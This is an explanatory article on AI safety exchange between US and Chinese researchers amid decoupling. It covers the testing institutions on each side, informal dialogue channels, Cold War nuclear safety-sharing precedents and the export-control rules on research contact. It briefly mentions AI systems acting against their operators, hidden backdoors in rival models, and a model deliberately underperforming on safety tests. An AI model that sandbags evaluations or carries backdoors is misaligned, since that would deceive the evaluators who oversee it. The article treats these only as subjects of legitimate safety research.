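# AI safety exchange between U.S. and Chinese researchers under technological decoupling

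## The two research communities and the channels between them

In AI safety exchange between the United States and China, researchers from the two countries discuss, and sometimes study together, how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They do this through unofficial dialogues, conferences, joint statements and co-authored papers, and by reading each other's published work. The harms include misuse, as when a language model helps someone make a pathogen, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. The two countries matter more than others because they own most of the computing power used for AI. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest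 AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent.

This contact continues under decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment, technology and research ties between the two countries. It is unclear whether researchers can pass working practices to the other side through this contact, and whether the contact could survive a wider break.

Decoupling could disrupt a good deal of joint research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety specifically, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author. The paper's data series leaves out 2023 and 2024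 because the data for those years are incomplete, so it shows little of what happened after Washington introduced broad chip controls in October 2022. Collaboration in industry goes back further. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and a team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that made much deeper neural networks trainable and that developers worldwide adopted.

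### What decoupling consists of

The best-known part is the export controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the U.S. Commerce Department, requires licenses to export the most advanced graphics processors, which developers use to train and run large models. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a license to ship these chips to roughly 40 countries, or to any buyer headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese company could still rent time on such chips in a third country. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets that practice by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered firms. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which shipments need a license.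 Less advanced chips remain outside the controls, and President Trump called selling those "a good thing," according to CBS News's *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips*.

The rules for models themselves are less settled. The same rule removed a Biden-era export control on model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Yet earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department had used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

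An American company that takes certain foreign investment must report the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews it for national security risks, and other rules limit American investment abroad. Academics face research-security rules. Bucknall and colleagues write that these typically call for researchers to consider whether others could misuse their results, look into a partner's military links, and check names and items against sanctions and export-control lists. They add that few of these checks take account of the particular technology, so a researcher who wants to work with a Chinese colleague on methods for testing models, for example, gets little help in judging whether that topic is sensitive.

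### Verifiability, controllability and explainability

Much of what the two communities might usefully share concerns three properties of AI systems.

A claim about an AI system, or about the computers behind it, is verifiable if someone who does not trust the claimant can check it. Suppose a company says that the language model it now sells is the same one it tested last spring to see whether it would help someone make nerve agents, and that nobody has retrained it since. Customers have to take the company's word for this, but an outside inspector could check the claim if they could reliably match a digital fingerprint of the tested model against the model now running on the company's servers.

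Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct, limit and stop an AI system. For example, a language model agent, which carries out a task by itself over many steps, might be tidying a mailbox. Its owner tells it to delete nothing and, halfway through, tells it to stop. The owner controls the agent to the extent that it obeys both instructions, even though stopping leaves the job unfinished.

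Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced an output, either from what the system discloses or by studying its internal workings. For example, a model might advise against hiring an applicant, citing only experience in its written reasons. If a researcher changes only the applicant's name and the advice flips, the written reasons left out something that affected the advice, and the researcher has to look for it inside the model.

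Verifiability is especially important between rivals. A Chinese laboratory might have excellent control over its model, but this would do little to reassure an American agency that couldn't check it, and checking usually requires access. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers have argued for access to the systems being assessed, saying that nobody can evaluate a model properly without it, and that people in Washington can easily read this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Both the argument and the suspicion may be sincere, which is part of what makes the problem hard.

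### Kinds of channel and kinds of cooperation

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials participate in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Track II talks include only non-officials, such as academics, retired diplomats, and people from companies and research institutes.

The labels fit the Chinese side less neatly than the American. A retired vice minister who chairs a university center holds no government office, but she may have better access to the leadership than many serving officials. Yaqi Li's prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), says this closeness gives Chinese participants influence at home but leaves Western researchers wondering whether a co-author is offering independent analysis or a state message. American participants have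 roughly the opposite problem. Nobody doubts their independence, but they move in different professional circles from the people who brief Congress on AI and China.

Exchanges also differ in what the parties do together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. "Collaboration" is the joint pursuit of shared goals, and "cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent about AI without undertaking any joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. They concede that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction is useful here because the two kinds of work require different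 amounts of contact. Two laboratories that each promise to test for the same danger need to exchange little beyond the promise. If they build the test together, they have to share people, data or code, and the rules on research contact begin to restrict them.

### The American institutions

The U.S. government's main center of expertise in testing advanced models has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most of the literature still uses. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change is in keeping with an order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told agencies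 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old.

The center cannot license a model or block its release. Under voluntary agreements, it evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by running structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Its mandate, as given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes assessing "adversary" systems for weaknesses and hidden backdoors, and securing American dominance of international standards. So the people best qualified to discuss technical work with Chinese evaluators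 also have the job of reporting on Chinese models. They have reported on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that it published the trained parameters. Anyone can run and study such a model, so the center could examine it without any channel between the two countries.

The center's funding is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A director hired in April 2026 lost the post within days, his successor resigned after some months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the same report, the center no longer publishes its research, but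 on 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person could already do.

Even a well-funded center would have to withhold some of its work. One of its newer tools is a set of 600 chemistry questions written with Scale AI, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The developers keep the data private because a model that had seen the questions in training would spoil the test. Other work is classified. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Outside government, the companies do a great deal of safety research on their own models, while researchers at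 universities such as Berkeley and Stanford publish openly and are freer to meet whom they like.

### The Chinese institutions

China's nominal counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris. The fullest account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It describes a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home. CnAISDA does not test models itself. Geopolitechs goes further in *notes from the paris ai action summit*, calling CnAISDA a "loose network" with no secretariat or executive body rather than a concrete organization, and the Chinese name does end in the word for "network."

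Timing explains part of this. National AI safety institutes had begun to form an international network, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts that the network initially excluded China. CnAISDA gave China an organization to represent it internationally. Because it is a coalition, the government also did not have to choose one institute over the others. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible but call the exact relationship unclear.

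The members matter more than the umbrella. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the hub, to the point that the association's telephone number and address are Tsinghua's. The prominent figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Three members do evaluate models:

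- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body with direct government ties.

Their tests check for problems ranging from output that the government dislikes to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge. Another likely partner for foreign researchers is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the same month as the association.

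Working with some of these members is awkward for an American university. The Beijing Academy has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, since 2025. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under the industry ministry, coordinates the national semiconductor association and does testing for the military industry. A researcher who has to ask about a partner's military links would therefore find one within the body that represents Chinese AI safety abroad, although most of the scientists in it who work on safety are at other member institutions.

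The official bodies have had little direct contact. Asia Society judged that, as of mid-2026, U.S. officials, including those at the American center, had not engaged seriously with China's safety community. One obstacle is that the American center is an agency, while its Chinese counterpart is a network. Another is that the people on both sides who know how to test models mostly lack the authority to commit their governments.

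### The go-betweens

Private organizations have set up some of the channels between the two communities. Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, has run the safety forum at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference and written reports with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously an affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The Safe AI Forum, based in the United States, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which senior scientists from China and the West draft joint statements. In March 2026 its staff met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for advanced models. The Brookings Institution in Washington has run a dialogue with Tsinghua since 2019. Foundations, including the Berggruen Institute, the Minderoo Foundation and Open Philanthropy, pay for much of this work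 on the American side.

The China Focus essay argues that private money kept this network going. Climate cooperation depended on sponsorship by national leaders and shrank when that sponsorship ended, whereas a dialogue between a think tank and a university needs no treaty or government budget. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a Chinese university's freedom to host foreigners depends on the state, and American participants still need visas and legal advice. The essay also claims that research cooperation has intensified since 2025, citing a list of meetings and documents but no yearly counts. The list is decent evidence that contact continued, but it is harder to tell whether contact grew.

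### Two tests for every case

One test of a channel is whether it stayed open when relations worsened. This test is informative only if something strained the channel, such as a new sanction, a change of administration, or a canceled visit. Continued meetings are weaker evidence if senior people have stopped attending or nobody brings unpublished work any more. The government channel that opened in Geneva in 2024 fails the simplest version of this test, since it did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

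A signed commitment is not enough to show that an exchange changed how anyone builds, tests or checks AI systems. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies from several countries made safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs and that compliance among the others was patchy. Better evidence would be a laboratory adding a new test to its routine, or an agency adopting a definition worked out in a dialogue.

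In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published, with Concordia AI, a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, together with results from its own risk evaluations. The laboratory's methods clearly drew on international practice, but it is uncertain how its staff learned of that practice. They could have learned much of it by reading what Western developers had already put online. To credit a dialogue with such a change, one would want evidence connecting the meeting to the laboratory's work, such as its use of a method that participants discussed at the meeting before anyone had published it.

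## Nuclear precedents: sharing safety technology with a rival

Rival governments have shared safety technology before, and the best-known cases concern nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union designs for a lock that prevents unauthorized detonation. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material, until accusations of espionage ended the collaboration.

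### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. American officials first wanted these locks because the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a deranged person trying to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. In June 1962, his *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

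At about the same time, the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a case of a country that leads in a technology sharing some of it out of self-interest. A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted, so the United States stood to gain from better Soviet locks. It described the locks without revealing its warhead designs. The transfer was complete once the Soviets had the designs, so a later dispute could not interrupt it. Its effect is hard to trace because Soviet engineers had their own reasons to want locks and might have built them anyway.

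In *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article in the European Journal of International Relations, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why such a transfer could work. He argues that a safety technology's complexity affects how a state can share it. A state can explain a simple device to a rival without revealing weapons secrets, but sharing a complex technology requires trust and long personal contact between the two sides' specialists.

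One-point safety is harder to share with a rival than a lock. A weapon is one-point safe if an accidental detonation at any single point of its high explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. This depends on how the explosive and the nuclear material are arranged, so designers cannot add it to a finished warhead as they might add a lock. Anyone who wanted to help a rival achieve it could not just send a simple drawing, and would soon be discussing the rival's warhead and probably their own. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that he and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that Chinese weapons apparently lacked one-point safety.

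Yet a government may refuse to share even simple safety technology. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it. Their legal argument looks weak, since the treaty bans assistance to prevent weapons from spreading to states without them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States had also given the Soviet Union the basic idea of the lock. Agnew thought the refusal shortsighted. But by the 1980s American locks had become more elaborate and sat deeper inside the weapon, so officials may have had technical reasons for refusing that were better than their legal one. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected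 that China had since received such help from Russia.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it by the mid-1980s, because they disagreed about how to check the size of a test. In 1987, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts, both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. To settle the disagreement, the two sides decided that each would explode a nuclear device at its own test site, with both teams there to measure the explosion. The American and Soviet foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988.

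The United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, a method for estimating the yield of underground nuclear tests. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion sends out a faster shock wave, so the yield can be estimated from the record. According to a presidential statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States hoped the experiment would give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine American use of the method. The sharing was therefore quite self-interested, since the Americans explained their instrument to get permission to use it on Soviet soil.

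Explaining the measuring equipment took a lot of contact. In January 1988 a Soviet delegation toured an instrument trailer in Nevada and watched a cable-wrapping demonstration staged for them, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. By that summer the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and six Soviet scientists had been in Nevada for three earlier tests, the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported. The Soviet hosts let the Americans bring their own drilling rig and bore a hole to their own standards. The manager of the Energy Department's Nevada office told the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that the Nevada explosion, on 17 August 1988, cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the equipment. The Soviet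 test followed in September.

Neither side had to tell the other how its device worked, because the inspectors needed only the yield, which they could measure from the shock wave. But the Nevada manager later recalled, in an oral history held by UNLV, that hosting Soviet scientists had raised security concerns.

The experiment led the two governments to agree on how to verify the treaty, which they ratified in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists mattered more than any measuring procedure. Participants often say such things about projects they enjoyed, so the treaty is stronger evidence of the experiment's value. It is fairly clear that the scientists did not bring about the political opening by themselves. Relations had begun to thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and both governments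 had asked for the experiment because they wanted a technical question answered.

Private researchers could do part of this work without their governments. Before the official tests, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, announced plans to set off up to 15 tons of TNT in the Nevada desert and record the blasts at nearby seismic stations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. The blasts could test the instruments, but a foreign team needed government permission to measure a real nuclear test.

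The experiment ended because it had achieved its purpose. Many of the friendships lasted, and American and Russian laboratories worked together through the turmoil that followed the Soviet collapse. Official delegations met in Nevada in 2013 to celebrate the twenty-fifth anniversary. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* notes that both governments stayed silent on the thirtieth, in 2018. Russian veterans of the experiment wrote to Hecker that they hoped cooperation would resume, but personal ties could not restart the official program.

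### The laboratory exchanges with China

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories came into contact largely through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. Yang had befriended an American colleague when both were young researchers in Copenhagen in the 1960s. The American went to work at Los Alamos, and Yang visited the laboratory in 1978 with a Chinese scientific delegation. Over the next 16 years, Yang arranged visits in both directions, including Agnew's trip to Lop Nur. His ties to the Chinese weapons program were little known at the time, even in China.

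Work on nuclear material began with civilians in 1984, when the Energy Department's laboratories started training Chinese specialists in safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material so that nobody can divert it. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. Hecker credits this group with founding China's safeguards system, which China first applied at its two nuclear power plants. Unlike with the permissive action link, one can trace particular people from their training to what they built at home.

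Hecker wanted to extend the work to the military side. He had seen the Soviet collapse threaten the security of Russian nuclear material and feared similar trouble in China. In October 1994 he took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The visitors learned more about the Chinese program than any Americans had before, but they did not learn that the academy was conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur that same week. The researcher Hui Zhang, whose book Hecker cites, says the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads.

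The Chinese proposed eight areas for joint work, including shock-wave physics, computational physics, and laser fusion. Hecker recommended starting with scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust, and adding nuclear material control, weapons safety, and the conversion of military work to civilian uses. The State Department allowed only nonproliferation and safeguards. An interagency group supervised the contacts, partly because officials worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The restrictions kept weapons physics out of the program, but they also cut off most of the Americans' contact with the weapons scientists, who had little responsibility for guarding material. Hu Side, the Academy's former director, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its roughly 20,000 people did such work.

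The remaining cooperation was useful but modest. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting methods into one system for protecting nuclear material, but the program had little time to do more.

In 1995 a Chinese informant approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A House committee under Christopher Cox was later investigating whether American satellite companies had improved Chinese missiles, and in October 1998 it widened its inquiry to espionage at the weapons laboratories. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The New York Times publicized the story in March 1999,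 and Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him for his treatment in custody.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the espionage allegations for the Director of Central Intelligence, found that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to inform their own designs than to copy American warheads. But nobody showed that the laboratory exchanges were the source. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of the relevant period and so has an interest in the conclusion, says investigators have never proven the accusations of Chinese espionage there. The informant came forward two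 years before the first joint projects, which gives his claim some support but does not rule out leaks during the visits of the 1970s and 1980s.

The Jeremiah panel had urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. Instead, Congress and the agencies strongly discouraged them, and Beijing broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. From late 2003 officials tried to revive the program. General Qian Shaojun, then responsible for China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not "beneficial," because too many officials believed the Cox Report. The Obama administration did not supply the letter either. The dispute was partly about honor, because the report had led many Chinese people to think that their nuclear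 pioneers had merely copied stolen work, and Qian was among those who felt insulted.

Civilian work recovered. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues, and in 2016 a jointly planned training center for nuclear security opened outside Beijing. It is less certain how much of this reached the weapons complex, which had been Hecker's original worry. He writes in one place that the Americans cannot be sure how much the military side adopted after direct contact ended, and in another that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement seems safer, since the Americans had no direct way to check.

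Meetings outside government lasted longest. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and resumed work, as an academic, with some of the same Chinese weapons scientists. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes projects between 2014 and 2020 on securing nuclear and radioactive material against terrorists. China restricted its experts' foreign travel after 2013, so most meetings had to take place in Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit, reports that it co-hosted a Track II dialogue between American and Chinese experts at the training center there in July 2026, although rivalry between the governments had derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts in these later meetings could compare views, but they lacked the earlier program's authority to install equipment.

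The exchanges also had a drawback that Hecker is unusually frank about. In his view, Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than what was in American weapons. They saw research laboratories with close ties to universities, and the Academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Hecker regards this as legitimate learning and thinks China would have caught up regardless. A skeptic could accept his facts and still conclude that the visits helped a rival build better weapons institutions, even if no secrets leaked. This is a problem for anyone who applies Ding's argument. If sharing complex safety methods requires long personal contact, that contact will also teach visitors how the host organizes research, and no list of approved topics can prevent that.

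### How far the comparison with AI holds

The lock is a good model for AI safety in one respect. A government wants to control its own weapons, so it has a reason to use a better lock whoever designed it. Chinese and American developers of advanced AI also want their systems to obey them, including when told to stop. Sharing methods of control could therefore serve both sides even if they trusted each other very little.

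Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the system they protect. A permissive action link makes a bomb no more powerful, so Kennedy's officials did not have to worry that sharing the lock would strengthen a rival's bombs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those they preferred. Developers use this method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them much more helpful to ordinary users. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a method with a capability externality, a gain in a model's general performance that comes as a by-product of safety research. An American official deciding whether to approve the sharing of a new method of this kind would have to ask how much it would improve Chinese models.

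AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the technology. Governments ran all three nuclear exchanges. The American government controlled the warhead designs, employed or funded the scientists, and could decide what they said to foreigners. Companies develop most advanced AI, so an American official who wanted to give China a safety method might first have to persuade a company to share it. The company might refuse because the recipient sells competing models. But a company can often publish a method on its own initiative, which a Los Alamos physicist could never have done with a warhead design.

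Unlike reinforcement learning, a reporting format is about as separable as the lock. Suppose developers in both countries used the same form to record a safety test: which version of the model they tested, for what danger, how hard they tried to draw out its best performance, and what they found. A Chinese laboratory would not get a stronger model by adopting the form, and the American laboratory that wrote it would reveal nothing about how it trains its own. By Ding's reasoning, the form should also be easy to share, since someone can understand it by reading it. Bucknall and colleagues likewise judge that shared protocols and research on ways to verify claims about AI may suit cooperation between rivals.

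I would put more weight on this reply if a form did as much by itself as a lock does.

A form is useful to the other side only if the laboratory fills it in truthfully and shares it, whereas a lock works whether or not its owner is honest with foreigners. The entry on how hard the testers tried is also ambiguous, because one team might describe asking a model a question once as a thorough attempt, while another might mean spending weeks refining its prompts and giving the model tools. To make their results comparable, the two teams would probably have to watch each other work, as the Soviet visitors watched the Americans wrap cables in Nevada.

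A completed form can also be more sensitive than a blank one. If it records that a model helped with a particular step in making a nerve agent, a reader learns where the danger is and perhaps which model to use. Two laboratories could publish the same blank form now, but they would still have to decide which answers a rival may see.

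## The science agreement and the rules on research contact

American and Chinese researchers work under several sets of rules. The oldest, the Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology, encourages contact. Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed it on 31 January 1979. It was one of the first agreements between the two governments after they established diplomatic relations, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). Most later rules restrict contact through export controls, grant conditions, and limits on travel and data.

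### The agreement and its narrower renewal

The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years, but in August 2023 and again in February 2024 they extended it by only six months (South China Morning Post, 2024). It lapsed on 27 August 2024 while they were still negotiating. On 13 December they signed a protocol in Beijing that extends it for five years from the date of the lapse, so it runs until August 2029.

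The State Department published the text of the new agreement in April 2025. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three main changes, all of which the United States sought. The new agreement covers only work between government bodies in the hard sciences, whereas the old one also encouraged cooperation between universities and individual scholars, including in the social sciences. Under a new article on researcher safety, neither government should arbitrarily detain or harass people, or impose exit bans on them, in connection with work under the agreement. A new annex on the exchange of government data calls for both sides to be equally open.

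AI appears to fall outside the agreement. The State Department said in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies," which the U.S. government defines to include AI. One could argue that a study of how to test models for dangerous abilities does not develop AI, and so could qualify if two government laboratories did it. But an American agency would first have to clear the study with other agencies, which would have little reason to take the risk.

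There is little sign that the governments have used the renewed agreement. CSIS wrote in 2025 that cooperation between them remained highly constrained. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), a survey of scientific ties by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, lists student visits, a teaching seminar and Track II talks, and says that the agreement still covers public health, environmental science and disaster prevention. The article mentions no research projects under the agreement, though it was written to show that scientific ties were alive.

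China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, calls the new text a "narrow and weak bridge" that is still better than nothing. It does very little for AI safety. A Berkeley professor never needed the agreement to write a paper with a Tsinghua colleague, and could still do so after it lapsed. The new text's narrower scope may matter more in China. According to CSIS, the Chinese government had read the old text as support for cooperation outside government too, so a Chinese university could have cited it when asking to host foreigners.

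### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover technical information and software as well as goods. A researcher who wants to share something with a Chinese colleague can work through the regulations in order.

She should first ask whether the information is public. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that published information, except for some encryption software, is not subject to the regulations and needs no license. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) extends this to a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author, a journal's reviewers or the organizers of an open conference, if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

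Unpublished work may still qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) traces the exclusion to a Reagan administration directive that remains in force. It covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The results are exempt from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that a project loses this protection if a sponsor must approve publication or if the team agrees to limit its members by citizenship. So a university that promises a sponsor to keep Chinese nationals off a project may bring that project under export controls.

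The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not everything that goes into it. Controlled technology given to researchers for their work stays controlled under a note to BIS's rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. A professor who tests a company's confidential software may publish her own findings, but she can't assume she may show the software to a foreign student.

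Whatever remains is subject to the regulations, but whether it needs a license depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and employer, and what the recipient will do with it. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a U.S. permanent resident. Letting someone inspect an item or having a conversation can count as a release, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*.

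### A paper, a call and a visit

An American researcher does not need a license to post a paper on a new way to detect when a language model is deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Staff at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence may read it even though the Academy is on the Entity List, because that list restricts only items subject to the regulations. Financial sanctions follow different rules and became the subject of a dispute at the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

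Suppose a U.S. researcher wants to explain a new AI safety testing method to a colleague in Shanghai on a video call before she has written the paper. If she works at a university, plans to publish, and has accepted no restrictions, the fundamental research exclusion covers the call. If she works for a company that intends to keep the method secret, the exclusion does not apply and the call is an export to China. She might still not need a license, since many testing methods are not on any control list, but she usually would if the colleague's employer were on the Entity List.

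Her company could avoid the problem by posting the method online before the call, because published work is exempt from the license requirement. The exemption protects open science as a whole, and requiring a license for information that anyone can download would achieve nothing, though it seems odd that she may publish a method she may not share privately.

The hardest case is giving a visitor access to a closed model, whose developer keeps the trained parameters private. Showing the visitor unpublished source code is plainly a release, but letting the visitor type questions into the model long seemed different. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. By the same reasoning, a visitor who only read a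 model's answers would not have received an export.

The Commerce Department took another view on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel for the department to treat access to a model as an export. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions that month, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

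The government never published the letters in the Federal Register, its official journal of rules, so a university host who read only the regulations would not have known about the order. The November 2026 rule that ended the general control on model weights does not settle what a host may allow, because the letters relied on other legal provisions. A cautious host could let a Chinese visitor test an open-weight model, or a commercial model that Chinese nationals may already use. That would be enough to compare test methods, but not to check an American company's claims about its most advanced unreleased system.

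### Conditions on grants

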